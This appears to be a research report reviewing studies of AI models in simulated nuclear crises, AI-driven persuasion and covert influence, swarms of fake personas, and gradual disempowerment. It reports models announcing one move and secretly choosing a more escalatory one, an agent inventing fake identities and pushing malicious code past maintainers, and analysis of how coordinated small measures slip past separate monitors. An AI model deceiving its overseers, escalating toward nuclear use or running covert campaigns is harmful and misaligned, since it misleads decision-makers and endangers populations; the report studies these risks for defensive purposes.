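On each turn, a model assessed the situation and its opponent, and then predicted the opponent's next action. It then announced what it intended to do and privately chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Both sides acted at the same time, and each saw the other's announcement only afterwards. The actions formed a ladder of 30 steps, from complete surrender through sanctions and conventional war to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and population centres. The models saw a description of each step but not its numerical value.

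The side that chose the higher step usually gained territory, and a large enough lead won the game. Each model played a side 14 times, and the table shows the share of those times that it reached each step or a higher one.

| Model | Nuclear signalling | Limited nuclear use | Nuclear threat against cities | All-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 79% | 29% | 7% |
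| GPT-5.2 | 93% | 64% | 36% | 14% |

Both sides engaged in nuclear signalling, such as announcing that nuclear weapons were under consideration or moving them forward, in 20 of 21 games (95%). At least one side reached limited nuclear use in 20 of 21 games as well, so the two figures are easy to confuse. King's College London's announcement, *Artificial intelligence under nuclear pressure*, opens with models "threatening nuclear strikes in 95% of scenarios" and later gives 95% for use. No single model reached limited nuclear use in more than 86% of its games, although Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026) reports that all the models used tactical nuclear weapons repeatedly in nearly all the simulations.

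Even the 95% figure for nuclear use may be slightly too high. Two steps on the escalation ladder are threats against cities, but they rank above limited nuclear use, so a model that only made such a threat would count as having used a nuclear weapon. Claude once chose this kind of threat because it stayed "below actual nuclear use".

The game also had random accidents: whenever a model chose a nuclear step, there was a 5% to 15% chance that the software would raise that choice by up to three steps. *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, a critique on the web forum LessWrong, objects that accidents could only escalate and that Payne counted the results among the models' own actions. There were 46 accidents, and they caused two of the three all-out nuclear attacks. Both were by GPT-5.2, which had chosen a final warning in one case and several strikes on military targets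 in the other. Gemini launched the third attack deliberately. The critique is right that GPT-5.2's 14% in the table is a poor measure of what the model was willing to do.

Nuclear threats and strikes seldom made the other side back down. Opponents de-escalated after 25% of all nuclear-level actions and after 18% of those at the level of nuclear use. *Shall we play a game?* (Payne, 2026), a short article about the study, gives the 25% figure for nuclear use alone. The game's timing may have contributed to these low rates, since an announcement that arrives together with the action cannot prevent the opponent's move that turn.

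### Concessions and deadlines

Eight of the 30 steps were concessions, ranging from a symbolic gesture to complete surrender. No model chose any of them in 658 decisions. The mildest action any model took, returning all forces to their pre-crisis positions, accounted for 6.9% of choices. Payne suggests that training may have taught the models to escalate but not to give in, or that they treated any concession as ruinous to their reputation.

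The game's rules are a simpler explanation. A concession usually meant losing territory at once, and the opponent could not give anything in return. The models also read in the scenarios that backing down would drive away allies or invite new challenges. Tolvia might drop its toll in exchange for access to Marenia's banks, but the game did not allow such trades. The unused concessions are therefore weak evidence of what models would do if conceding on one issue gained them something on another.

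GPT-5.2 escalated further and won more often when games had a deadline. Nine games had no deadline and could last up to 40 turns, while the other 12 had deadlines of 12 to 20 turns. Without a deadline, GPT-5.2 reached nuclear use 17% of the time and lost every game against another model. With a deadline, it reached nuclear use every time and won 75% of its games. In one game with a deadline, Gemini predicted that GPT-5.2 would stick to conventional war because it had shown restraint for 18 turns. GPT-5.2 then chose a campaign of nuclear strikes.

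A deadline removes a major reason for restraint because nobody can retaliate after the last turn. If territory then decides the winner, a losing player risks nothing by launching a huge attack. A real war would continue after the deadline, and the survivors would have to live with the damage. The scenarios with deadlines were also more extreme. In one, the instructions described a rival about to launch a first strike and added, "Success requires decisive nuclear action". Payne acknowledges that he cannot fully separate the effect of the deadlines from that of the rest of the scenarios.

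Still, a model that is restrained in an open-ended test may behave differently near a deadline. If Marenia's cabinet tested its planner on a dispute with no time limit, it would learn little about what the planner might recommend the night before an ultimatum expired.

Escalation also depended on which models played each other. In the same scenario, two copies of GPT-5.2 played 40 turns without going beyond nuclear signalling, while a 16-turn game between Claude and Gemini reached a nuclear threat against cities. GPT-5.2's restraint did not reduce escalation by its other opponents, which came to treat escalation as safe.

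The models did not reliably do what they announced. When Claude chose a mild action, the action matched what it had announced 84% of the time. When it chose an action between a nuclear test and limited nuclear use, the action went further than announced 70% of the time. Even if such a planner had been honest over small matters, a government could not safely assume that it would be honest in a serious crisis.

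### Why a larger study found so little nuclear use

Jensen and colleagues tested eight models on 151 scenarios written by experts in international relations. Escalation was the subject of 76 scenarios, and the rest were about arms control, stopping another country's nuclear programme, and whether to build nuclear weapons. They varied the country that the model was advising and parts of the wording, and gave each model every version five times, which produced about 380,000 answers.

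In the escalation scenarios, a model could recommend no escalation, a threat of conventional force, the use of conventional force, a nuclear threat or nuclear use. The share of answers that recommended either nuclear option ranged from 8% for ERNIE to 23% for GLM, both Chinese models. Almost all of these answers recommended a threat rather than use. Gemini 3.1 Pro recommended nuclear use most often, in 1.9% of its answers, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did.

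| | Payne | Jensen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Play a whole crisis against another model | Advise a government on one decision |
| Choices | 30 steps, 10 of them nuclear | Five options, two of them nuclear |
| Score | Territory won | None |
| Nuclear use | 95% of games | Under 2% of each model's answers |

GPT-5.2 took part in both studies, so newer or safer models cannot be the whole explanation for the difference. Much of it comes from how the researchers counted. A game in Payne's study involved about 31 choices on average, and a single nuclear strike was enough for the game to count as nuclear. According to the LessWrong critique, even the most aggressive model chose nuclear use or a higher step in at most 11% of its actions. If each of the 31 choices had an independent 10% chance of being nuclear use, 96% of games would include at least one. With a 2% chance, 47% would. Real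 choices are not independent, because one escalation provokes another, but the calculation shows how a choice that models rarely make can still occur in many long games.

Counting does not explain the whole difference, since 11% is still well above 2%. Payne's models also faced an escalating opponent and a score that rewarded going further than that opponent. Jensen and colleagues asked for a single recommendation, and the scenario ended there. Dramatic wording probably mattered less. When Jensen and colleagues added sentences about a threat to the state's survival and a possible strategic nuclear strike, the share of nuclear recommendations rose by 4.2 percentage points for GPT-5.2 and by at most 8.3 for any model.

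The country being advised made a bigger difference. The models recommended a nuclear option in 31% of answers for North Korea and 10% for the United States. Some of this may reflect real differences in policy. For example, of the answers for China that the researchers examined closely, a quarter mentioned the country's promise not to use nuclear weapons first. Results from games between invented countries may therefore not apply to real ones.

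The answers also varied between runs. All five runs agreed on only 43% of escalation prompts, and on 24% a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs but not in others. DeepSeek was inconsistent about nuclear options on 42% of the prompts. Such inconsistency could harm a joint plan in the same way as the Civilization agents' poor follow-through.

Gemini was the most consistent model on escalation, but it also recommended nuclear use most often. Restraint in a crisis did not predict cooperation elsewhere. Claude was among the least forceful models on escalation but refused to cooperate on arms control more often than five of the other seven models.

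Some of these refusals may be a product of the multiple-choice format. When the researchers repeated a sample of questions with "None of the above" as an extra option, the models chose it in 14 of 24 answers about arms control, each time proposing conditional cooperation, and in 12 of 64 answers about escalation. Models that rejected the listed options tended to combine them or attach conditions, such as diplomacy backed by pressure, rather than propose something entirely new. This is modest evidence that models propose combinations when the format allows it, but nobody tested whether the combinations would have worked.

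### Does the objective cause the escalation?

In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, Dustin League and William Dawson (2026) of Lawrence Livermore, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, describe a simulated border crisis between two nuclear-armed countries, Red and Blue. The AI players set their own goals and wrote their moves freely instead of choosing from a menu. The researchers expected them to escalate, but at first the players avoided war, although they carried out nuclear demonstrations. When the researchers gave Red new tactical nuclear weapons, the players avoided war again and carried out no demonstrations. The researchers then told Red to resolve the dispute on its own terms, and the players used nuclear weapons.

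League and Dawson suspect that escalation comes more from the goals a game sets than from the models. Ankit Panda and Andrew Reddie, whom they quote, blame the models' training text, which contains much more about threats and nuclear strategy than about calming a crisis. League and Dawson ran each version only a few times, and they say they cannot tell which explanation is right.

The two explanations are compatible. GPT-5.2 and Claude behaved very differently under Payne's rules, so the rules cannot fully explain the models' behaviour. But the low rate of nuclear use in the benchmark, where no model was given a score to maximise, fits the idea that goals matter a lot. If so, the risk is hard to avoid in joint optimisation, because a joint planner must have an objective. Marenia's planner would begin with an instruction much like the one League and Dawson gave to Red.

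League and Dawson propose to test this with one fixed model in one scenario. Some players would receive a goal and others would set their own. Within each group, some would choose moves from a menu and others would write them freely. They estimate that a few hundred runs would be enough.

More detailed scenarios can also produce more restrained behaviour. In *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, an article for the British defence research institute RUSI, Leo Keay describes simulations of a war over Taiwan in 2030 and a wider war among the United States, China and Russia in 2035. Nuclear use tended to occur when one side was about to lose a conventional campaign, and it usually remained limited. The most common outcomes were stalemates, pauses or bargaining after severe damage. Keay gave the model military doctrine, historical cases and lessons from wargames, and required it to weigh escalation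 against restraint, so the results may partly reflect the material he supplied. He does not give rates that can be compared with Payne's.

### Economic, security and political choices

A joint planner needs to choose several kinds of action at once, and one recent experiment tested something fairly close to this. *LLMs as Strategic Actors* (Solopova, Skorik and colleagues, 2026) compared six models with groups of university students in four teaching simulations. Three were about international politics in the Middle East, Taiwan and the Arctic, and the fourth was about a wildfire in the United States. In each round, every government or organisation took one economic, one security and one political action, each chosen from a list of three to six options.

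In the first round, the models made the same choice as the students in 25% to 54% of cases. In the second round, which the wildfire simulation did not have, agreement fell to 16% to 33%, about what random picks from lists of this length would produce. The researchers suggest that models and people update their strategies differently as a crisis becomes more complicated.

The set-up could also explain the drop. The students discussed the results of the first round before they chose again, but the models were told to give both rounds in a single answer. In the international simulations, a single model also made the decisions for every government, so it was not facing independent rivals.

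Both the students and the models took more severe actions in the second round. But the models' explanations emphasised stability and cooperation, and about a third focused mainly on avoiding escalation. A reassuring explanation is therefore weak evidence that a plan is mild. Marenia's ministers would need to examine the actual sanctions and naval movements the planner recommended, even if it described them as steps towards stability.

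The study does not measure joint planning. Solopova and colleagues compared each choice with the students' choice in the same category and rated its severity separately, but they did not assess whether the three actions supported or undermined one another. A model that matched the students on sanctions and diplomacy but added a military exercise that made the diplomacy pointless would still score two out of three.

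### Pressure between allies

*Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (Adl and Williams, 2026) simulates a crisis between allies over American attempts to acquire Greenland. Eight models played the United States, Denmark, Greenland, NATO, Russia and Canada. In each of five rounds, every player chose one of eight actions, including economic pressure, a military show of force, an appeal to an international institution, a direct offer and a concession.

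In the games played in English, 10.7% of the models' actions were escalatory when the instructions were worded neutrally, 28.6% when they presented American coercion as a real possibility, and 10.9% when they stressed international law and Greenland's right to decide its own future. All eight models became more escalatory under the coercion wording, though the increase was very small for Claude Opus 4.7 and large for the Chinese model Kimi K2.6.

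When Adl and Williams gave Russia the role of a spoiler that benefits from division in NATO, the share of escalatory actions was lower, at 16.1% against 22.2%. They had expected Russia to make matters worse, and suggest that a visible troublemaker may have encouraged the others to show restraint and turn to institutions.

These numbers should be treated with caution because the archive contains many games with artificial answers from test software. Adl and Williams set aside the Danish and Chinese results for this reason, but their English sample appears to include such games. Its number of observations matches the full set of 2,572 English games, of which they class 317 as artificial and 70 as uncertain. If those 387 games are spread evenly across the wordings, they could explain much of the increase under the coercion wording, but not all of it.

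The Greenland players could choose actions from several domains, but only one per round. Under that rule, Marenia's planner could freeze accounts in one round and slow the cranes in the next, but it could not set the strength of each so that the two reinforced each other. Payne's ladder has the same limitation, and it also ranks sanctions below military action, as if they were a milder form of the same thing. A joint planner might combine harsh sanctions with a partial withdrawal of the navy, which has no single place on a ladder. These simulations mostly test how willing a model is to escalate, which is only part of how a joint planner behaves.

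### Fictional stakes, languages and newer models

A model may also treat a simulated war differently from a real one. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026), several models refused to answer when asked directly whether to launch a nuclear strike, but all nine models tested answered when the same decision was a move in an academic game. The game made a strike unusually easy to choose, because only one country had nuclear weapons and launching them won immediately, with no chance of retaliation.

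In one experiment, every model received the same history of nine rounds, and only the language changed before the tenth. Jensen and colleagues, whose own prompts were all in English, report that some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often in Japanese than in English. A ministry that tested a planner in one language and used it in another could therefore get quite different advice from what it saw in testing.

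Refusing a direct question is not necessarily a safeguard, since military users would probably need a model that discusses nuclear strategy. A model that chooses a strike in a game would not necessarily recommend one to a president. Researchers who run crisis simulations need to check what the models believe about the stakes, as AISI did after its hacking tests.

All these results are also specific to the model versions tested. AISI's hacking tests included Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, which are newer than any model in these crisis studies. The newer models could be more restrained, or just better at finding the move that the rules reward. Researchers would need to run new games to find out, and Payne's 21 games are too few to serve as a precise baseline.

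Nobody in these studies had to act on the models' advice. An official might reject a bad recommendation, or give it more weight because it came with a long, confident explanation. Jensen and colleagues recommend studying how people and models make such decisions together, and collecting experts' answers to the same scenarios for comparison.

### How to test joint planning itself

An experiment on joint planning would have to let players combine measures, and it would have to compare one planner with several. The dispute over the strait could serve as the scenario. On each turn, Marenia would set the strength of its sanctions, cyber operations, naval pressure and publicity, and could offer concessions such as access to its banks. The researchers would program into the simulation how much each measure changes the effects of the others. Four versions of Marenia would play the same crisis.

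| Who plans for Marenia | Objective | Information |
|---|---|---|
| Four agents | Each domain's own measure of success | Own domain only |
| Four agents | Toll-free ships | Own domain only |
| Four agents that exchange messages | Toll-free ships | All domains |
| One agent | Toll-free ships | All domains |

Comparing the first two versions would show the effect of a shared objective, and comparing the second and third would show the effect of shared information. If the single agent did better than the agents that exchanged messages, using one planner would have an advantage beyond the shared objective and information.

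A planner could get a good result by simply applying more pressure everywhere, without accounting for the couplings. To check for this, the researchers could change how strongly the sanctions and the port slowdown reinforce each other. A joint planner should respond by changing the strength of both measures. The researchers could also replay a successful plan with one measure removed, to find out how much the plan depended on all of them. In other runs, they could give the planner an exaggerated estimate of a coupling and see whether it detects the error from Tolvia's reactions.

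The researchers would repeat the games with and without a deadline, and with and without the neighbour's grain in the objective, to separate the effects of the objective from those of the planner. They would record the number of toll-free ships, the harm to the neighbour, any use of force and any settlement. With about 80 games in each version, they would have a good chance of detecting an increase in the use of force from 20% to 40% of games. Testing several models and wordings would multiply that number, but the total could still be far smaller than the benchmark's 380,000 answers.

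People should play Tolvia in at least some of the games, since a model might recognise another model's habits more easily than a government would. At the end of each turn, these players would estimate the chance that Marenia was about to attack. The researchers could then compare games in which all four measures arrived in the same week with games in which they arrived a month apart. If estimates were much higher in the same-week games, the timing alone would be making Tolvia more likely to strike first.

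## How could one system influence a society without any single step standing out?

Coordinated influence means steering a population, market or government with several kinds of action planned together. It can be open and harmless, as when a government raises the tobacco tax, bans cigarette advertising and pays for clinics that help smokers quit. Most attempts to change what people do rely on only one kind of tool. Persuasion offers people reasons, and they usually know who is talking. Propaganda spreads one-sided messages through a whole population. Lobbyists put their case to officials directly, and many countries make them register.

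Coordinated actions are more troubling when nobody can see that they belong together. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) defines covert influence operations as "deceptive attempts to manipulate public opinion or influence political outcomes" by people who hide their identity or intentions. Most known operations of this kind stay within the social domain. A joint planner could add money and hacking, and keep each action small enough to look like ordinary business.

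### How small measures add up

Suppose Tolvia's parliament is about to vote on the toll. One member, from a fishing town, will vote against it only if her town can manage without its share of the money, she has a respectable public reason, and she expects her voters to agree. Each condition independently has a 30% chance of being true, so she has a 2.7% chance of voting against the toll.

Marenia can raise the chance of each condition to 70%. A loan to the town provides the money, a leak about officials who pocketed toll revenue supplies the reason, and a run of messages stirs up the voters. Each measure alone raises the chance of her vote to 6.3%, a gain of 3.6 percentage points. All three together raise it to 34%, a gain of almost 32 points, which is about three times the sum of the separate gains. This larger gain depends on timing, because the leak will be old news in a month.

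An investigator who looked only at the loan would see a small favour with a small effect. If any one of the three conditions were enough to win her vote, the measures would overlap, as the blockade and the crane slowdown do, and the combined gain would be about half the sum of the separate gains. The plan also has a weakness that separate measures lack, because if a journalist traces the loan to Marenia, voters may start to doubt the leak and the messages too, even if the leak was accurate.

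### What four agencies miss

Four Tolvian agencies could each notice part of such a campaign. The bank regulator counts unusual foreign payments, the computer security agency counts break-ins, the coastguard counts ships loitering offshore, and the election office counts new accounts that post about politics. Each week, every agency calculates how many standard deviations its count is above average and raises an alarm at 3. If the counts follow a normal distribution, a given agency will raise a false alarm in 0.13% of ordinary weeks.

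Now a campaign raises every count by 1.5 standard deviations. Each agency will raise the alarm only if chance adds at least another 1.5, which has a probability of 6.7%. The probability that at least one of the four raises the alarm is 1 − 0.933⁴, or about 24%.

If the agencies pooled their data, they could add the four independent readings, which gives a sum with a standard deviation of two, and then divide by two to bring the standard deviation back to one. The campaign adds 6 to the sum and so adds 3 to the pooled reading, which puts that reading at the threshold on average.

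| | Detects the campaign in a given week | False alarm in an ordinary week |
|---|---|---|
| Four separate alarms | 24% | 0.54% |
| One pooled alarm | 50% | 0.13% |

The pooled alarm would sound falsely about once in 14 years, compared with about once in three and a half years for the separate alarms together. Longer campaigns are also more likely to be detected. If chance variation is independent from week to week, a four-week campaign has a 94% chance of setting off the pooled alarm and a 67% chance of setting off at least one of the separate alarms.

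Tolvia would still need the separate alarms. If Marenia put all its effort into one domain and raised a single count by 6, the agency responsible would almost certainly notice in the first week, while the pooled alarm would still have only a 50% chance of going off that week.

The calculation assumes that the four counts vary independently in ordinary weeks, which they probably do not. A storm, a bank failure or an approaching election can raise several at once, and an election is also when a campaign is most likely. Suppose each pair of counts has a correlation of 0.3, a moderate tendency to rise and fall together. If the analysts ignore this, the pooled alarm will sound falsely about once every 16 months. If they raise its threshold to restore the old rate of false alarms, it will detect the campaign 21% of the time, no more often than the separate alarms would. The only remaining advantage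 of pooling would then be fewer false alarms.

A pooled alarm also gives little information about what is happening. Four somewhat high counts could mean a foreign campaign, a tense month or preparations for an attack, which is what a nervous rival state might conclude.

### How far a conversation can move someone

Researchers have measured the persuasive part of such a campaign far better than the rest. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 British adults, in which language models argued for a given position on one of 707 political issues. These conversations moved opinion by an average of 9.4 points on a 100-point scale, compared with a control group. The researchers estimate that the best combination of model, training and instructions would move it by 15.9 points, and by 26.5 among people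 who initially disagreed.

The models persuaded people mainly by giving them a lot of information. Tailoring the argument to the individual added less than one point. Telling the models to use facts and evidence added 2.3 points compared with simply telling them to be persuasive, but it also made the most persuasive models less accurate. In the most persuasive combinations, 29.7% of the checkable claims were inaccurate, compared with 16.0% on average.

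The false claims do not seem to have changed people's minds. When Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to make up information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. Accuracy, much like the omitted attributes in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem, seems to have suffered because the models made so many claims and their objective did not reward getting them right.

The effects partly faded. A month after talking to GPT-4o, people still showed 36% to 42% of the original change.

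Changing people's opinions and getting them to act are different tasks. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) asked participants to sign real petitions with their names and email addresses. Conversations with an AI, averaging seven minutes, raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another. The fact-heavy approach was among the best at changing opinions but the worst of eight at getting signatures. The conversations changed opinions mostly among people who had not supported the cause, but got signatures mostly from people who already did.

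One of the eight approaches let the model combine the other seven in any way. This raised signing by 23.7 points, against 21.2 for the best single approach, so combining techniques helped only slightly. All of the techniques were forms of talk, and the experiment did not test combining talk with money or a leak.

### Why quiet persuasion did so little

The people in those experiments were paid to discuss politics with a chatbot. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested something closer to a hidden campaign. They built a general-purpose chatbot, which American voters used for four weeks for tasks such as planning trips. For the next eight weeks, some of the 3,160 participants had a version that quietly argued against their view of universal basic income (a regular payment to everyone) whenever the topic fit naturally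 into a conversation.

The eight weeks shifted opinion by 0.034 standard deviations. At the end, the researchers gave another group a single open conversation about the policy, which shifted opinion by 0.36 standard deviations. These shifts correspond to changes of about 1 and 21 percentage points, respectively, in support for a payment of $1,500 a month.

One reason is that the chatbot had few openings. It raised the subject in only 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the stealth group never encountered it. But even for those who heard the argument, the estimated effect was only 0.068. Users whose habits gave the chatbot more openings heard the argument more often but were no more persuaded. A passing mention, typically about 54 words in all, may be too weak. The effect also looked larger among people who had an opening in the last day than among those who had one in the last week, which suggests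 that it faded quickly. However, people's own behaviour determined which group they were in, so the difference may have another cause.

Users rated the stealth version as slightly more biased and more intent on persuading them, and they were less willing to keep using it.

After five weeks of the experiment, only a third of the stealth group had encountered the argument, so Velez and colleagues added an economic news story and suggested economic topics on everyone's home page. Over the remaining three weeks, the share rose to 60%. A joint planner could prompt such conversations more crudely, through real events. If Marenia's blockade raised the price of bread, Tolvians would ask their chatbots about bread without any suggestion. This would probably not change many minds, since the most exposed users in the experiment were no easier to persuade than the rest.

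The study could overstate the chatbot's influence, because the researchers chose a topic on which opinions should be easy to move and paid people to hold at least ten conversations a week. It could also understate that influence, because they kept the chatbot restrained, did not train it specially to persuade, and told participants they were in a study.

### Crowds that one system controls

Another method is to change what people think everyone else believes. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025), in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, warn of swarms of AI personas, which are sets of agents with lasting identities and memories that pursue a shared goal while varying what they write. They adapt to people's reactions, work across platforms and need little supervision. One agent in the UK hacking test invented a few such identities by itself, and a swarm could have thousands.

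The danger is false consensus, where readers cannot tell that many accounts are repeating one operator's view. A crowd's average guess is often better than an expert's because individual errors cancel out, but only if people judge independently. The average of a thousand unbiased, independent guesses is typically about 32 times closer to the truth than a single guess. A thousand accounts repeating one operator's view provide no more evidence than one account.

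Investigators usually find fake accounts by looking for activity too similar to be independent. Agents that write in different styles and at different hours would be harder to find this way. Grassroots movements also act in bursts, so a stricter detector would also flag more genuine protesters.

Much of this is still a forecast, as Schroeder and colleagues acknowledge. In the best-studied precedent, Russia's 2016 campaign on Twitter, which had human operators, 1% of users saw 70% of the material, and researchers found no detectable effect on opinions or turnout. AI makes it cheaper to produce and test messages, but that does not guarantee a wider audience. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (2026), which examines Mali and Ethiopia, describes a hybrid as more plausible in the near term, with AI producing messages in volume and people providing local knowledge and judgement.

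Laboratory evidence suggests that a minority of AI agents may disrupt a group more easily than lead it. In Chen, Liu and colleagues' *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups* (2026), people and AI agents met in random pairs for 40 rounds and described the same abstract shape. When agents made up an eighth of the group, agreement was 8% stronger than in an all-human group, and it formed around the people's descriptions. When they made up a third, agreement fell by 23%. When they made up three quarters, agreement recovered, but the group had adopted the agents' view of the shape as triangles and squares instead of a sitting rabbit. These proportions may not apply to a public debate, because the agents were not trying to persuade anyone and people care more about politics than about shapes.

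Simple rewards from bots had even less effect. In *A field experiment of social influence and behavioral contagion with bots*, Oda, Makovi and colleagues (2026) gave Reddit users symbolic awards from accounts that looked either human or automated. The awards did not make people post more. Users who won a bot's "lottery" posted less than those who got nothing, though this result could be due to chance because the study included so many comparisons.

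### What real campaigns have achieved

Most known campaigns that use AI have reached small audiences. OpenAI examined one that spread false claims about stolen ChatGPT user data and placed it in Category One, the lowest level of the Breakout Scale, which rates how far an operation spreads. Category One covers activity that stays on one platform and does not catch on. Most of the campaign's posts drew little or no visible response.

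A Chinese effort described in OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) looks more like coordinated influence. A user linked to Chinese law enforcement had asked ChatGPT to edit status reports on it, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026). MLex's *OpenAI says it disrupted AI use in Chinese operation against Japanese PM* (2026) lists tactics including AI-made content and thousands of fake accounts that reported dissidents' accounts. The fake accounts were meant to remove opposing voices, while the AI-made content added friendly ones. People seem to have directed the planning, and ChatGPT refused to help the user plan a campaign to discredit Japan's prime minister.

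These cases are a biased sample because companies are more likely to detect careless operations. Counts of likes and shares would also miss a campaign aimed at a few officials. The cases are good evidence that many campaigns fail, but weak evidence of how well the best ones work.

### Markets need less persuasion

A campaign to mislead traders might need to convince them for only a few minutes. A bet on falling prices makes money in a panic even if everyone learns the truth by evening. Political persuasion is limited because its effects fade, but that matters much less here, and the profits could pay for the next attempt.

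The Atlantic Council's *Agentic AI opens the door to weaponizing financial systems* argues that AI agents could run such campaigns at scale. In one scenario, criminals time a ransomware attack, which locks computers until the victim pays, to coincide with bets against regional banks. The disruption causes panic, and the criminals profit from their bets. In another, North Korean hackers time sales of stolen cryptocurrency to match false stories.

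This article is commentary, and most of it describes what might happen. Its main recent example is a set of odd trading events in March 2025 that supposedly suggested tampering with the data behind trading models. The article gives no source for this example and says the details are confidential, so outsiders cannot check it.

No AI system is publicly known to have combined a break-in, a rumour and a trade, although there is better evidence for the separate parts, such as the false Associated Press tweet and the program that learned to manipulate a price. Such a campaign would leave records, because somebody has to hold the bet before the price falls. A market regulator could look for large bets placed shortly before a cyberattack if the computer security agency reports the attack to it.

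### Losing influence without a plotter

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues from six premises that people could also lose control of their society without any campaign, through ordinary decisions to replace people with AI.

1. Economies, cultures and states serve people fairly well at present, but nothing guarantees that they always will.
2. People keep them that way partly on purpose, by voting and choosing what to buy, and partly because these systems cannot run without human work and thought.
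3. As AI takes over the work and thought, both sources of influence weaken.
4. Where these systems already reward harmful behaviour, AI may pursue the rewards more effectively than people do.
5. The systems affect one another, so trouble in one can make the others worse.
6. If all of them drift away from what people want, people could lose the power to direct their future, and eventually even to meet their basic needs.

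Companies need people both to make things and to buy them. In the United States, workers have received about 60% of national income for more than a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy. If AI did the work, most people would lose their wages and much of their influence over what companies produce.

Culture has depended on people to pass it on. A belief that ruined its followers tended to disappear with them, which roughly limited how harmful a lasting belief could be. AI systems that write, recommend and discuss ideas among themselves could keep a belief in circulation even if it ruined the people who held it.

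States have needed taxpayers, soldiers and officials, any of whom can refuse to cooperate. Governments funded mainly by oil revenue already depend less on their citizens and tend to be less answerable to them. Marenia, which exports oil, might be an example. A state funded by taxes on AI companies and guarded by machines would need its citizens even less.

People usually respond to trouble in one system by calling on another, and the fifth premise is about why that might fail. If the state taxes AI companies and shares out the money, citizens depend on the state for their income, but the state no longer depends on their work, so they have less to bargain with if it treats them badly. If the state instead protects people from manipulative AI content, it gains power over what voters read. Companies that grow rich from AI can spend their money on lobbying and advertising against both policies.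 Each step may look sensible to whoever takes it, and every AI system involved may be doing what its owner asked.

### Would people really let it happen?

The web essay *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* objects that wages are not the only source of economic power. People would still own the companies and the machines, and AI could invest on their behalf. Those without property would lose out badly, but a few rich and powerful people would still control society. The essay gives a rough guess that everyone losing control even though AI does what its developers intend is ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

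Defenders of the argument can reply that ownership is only as secure as the state that enforces it. Someone who lives entirely on investments cannot earn back what they lose, as a worker can. People can also keep formal control after losing real power, as British monarchs have, even though the government still acts in their name. The comparison is imperfect, because the monarchs gave up much of their power in response to revolts and the threat of more, so they knew they were losing it. The objection seems to be strong against the claim that everyone would lose control, but to offer most people little comfort.

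A second, political objection is that people will still be able to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI, as *How to Count AIs* (2026) points out. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) argues that institutions can protect a weak party by making a strong one lose heavily from conflict, but only while that loss remains large compared with what the strong party can produce. Laws could still bind an AI after people had lost their bargaining power, but that would depend on whoever enforced them.

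Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, thinks the scenario includes feedback that makes matters worse but leaves out conflict that would slow the decline, such as strikes, protests and new political movements. He expects fear of advanced AI to cause upheaval before the technology arrives. Kulveit and colleagues partly anticipate this objection, because they expect AI surveillance and automated police to make protest less effective. But a government would have to build those systems first, and people could resist while it did.

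The slow pace should also help. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues that people will understand the problem better as it develops and could use AI to help solve it. But a company or country that holds back alone may lose business or military strength to one that does not, so companies and countries would need to agree to act as well as recognise the danger.

### Drift, steering and seizure

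*Beyond Accidents and Misuse* (Kilian, 2024) uses the term "structural risk" for dangers that arise from how AI interacts with institutions and incentives, rather than from a single fault or attack. Gradual disempowerment is one such risk. It is easy to confuse with a campaign by one AI system, or with a small group using such a system to take power.

| | Gradual disempowerment | Campaign by one system | Seizure of power by a small group |
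|---|---|---|---|
| Who intends the result | Nobody in particular | The operator, or the system if it has gone beyond its instructions | The group |
| Effect of switching off one planner | Almost none | The campaign stops, though its effects may last | The group loses a tool but may keep its power |
| Likely evidence | Slow changes in wages, taxes and who makes decisions | Separate actions whose timing and funding fit together | Secret control of forces, officials or AI systems |

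Drift towards needing fewer people would make a seizure of power easier, because a state with few soldiers and officials also has few people who could refuse an illegal order. A coordinated campaign could add to that drift, for example if a company used one to defeat laws that prevented it from replacing its workers.

The pooled alarm might catch a campaign but would probably miss the drift. Suppose one of Tolvia's counts rises steadily by 1.5 standard deviations over ten years, and the agency compares each week with the average of the previous year. The drift would put each week only about 0.08 standard deviations above that average, because the average would be rising too. Comparing each week with ten years earlier would reveal the drift, but it would also reveal every other change in Tolvia since then, and someone would have to decide which of those changes its people had wanted.

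## What could limit the risks, and at what cost?

An alarm can detect a coordinated campaign only after it has started. Governments can also act beforehand by restricting their own AI planners, reaching understandings with rivals, and making their ports and markets harder to shut down. Few researchers have tested these measures on a system that plans across domains, so most of the evidence comes from hacking tests, stock exchanges and past crises.

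### A person at every crossing

Marenia could let its planner recommend anything but require a person to approve each action that crosses from one domain into another. The simplest way to enforce this is to withhold the access such actions require. The cyber agency's agent would have no bank account, no email address and no link to the fleet. To email an engineer at Tolvia's port, it would need a single-use password from an official outside the agency.

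The UK hacking test is somewhat encouraging, because the GitHub maintainers were in effect approvers and they narrowly kept the agent's malicious code out. But a planner inside a ministry would have easier access to its approvers, who would usually be reading the planner's own account of why the action was necessary.

Approvers also tend to defer to machines. Brittain-Hale and Soldaat (2026), in *AI, Automation Bias, And The Defence Of Clausewitzian Command Judgement*, cite research in which people accepted demonstrably wrong automated recommendations 60% to 80% of the time. If one approver lets 70% of bad recommendations through, adding a second with the same habits reduces that to 49%, but only if the two judge independently. Two officers who check a target against the same outdated database will make the same mistake, so a second approver might not have saved the school at Minab.

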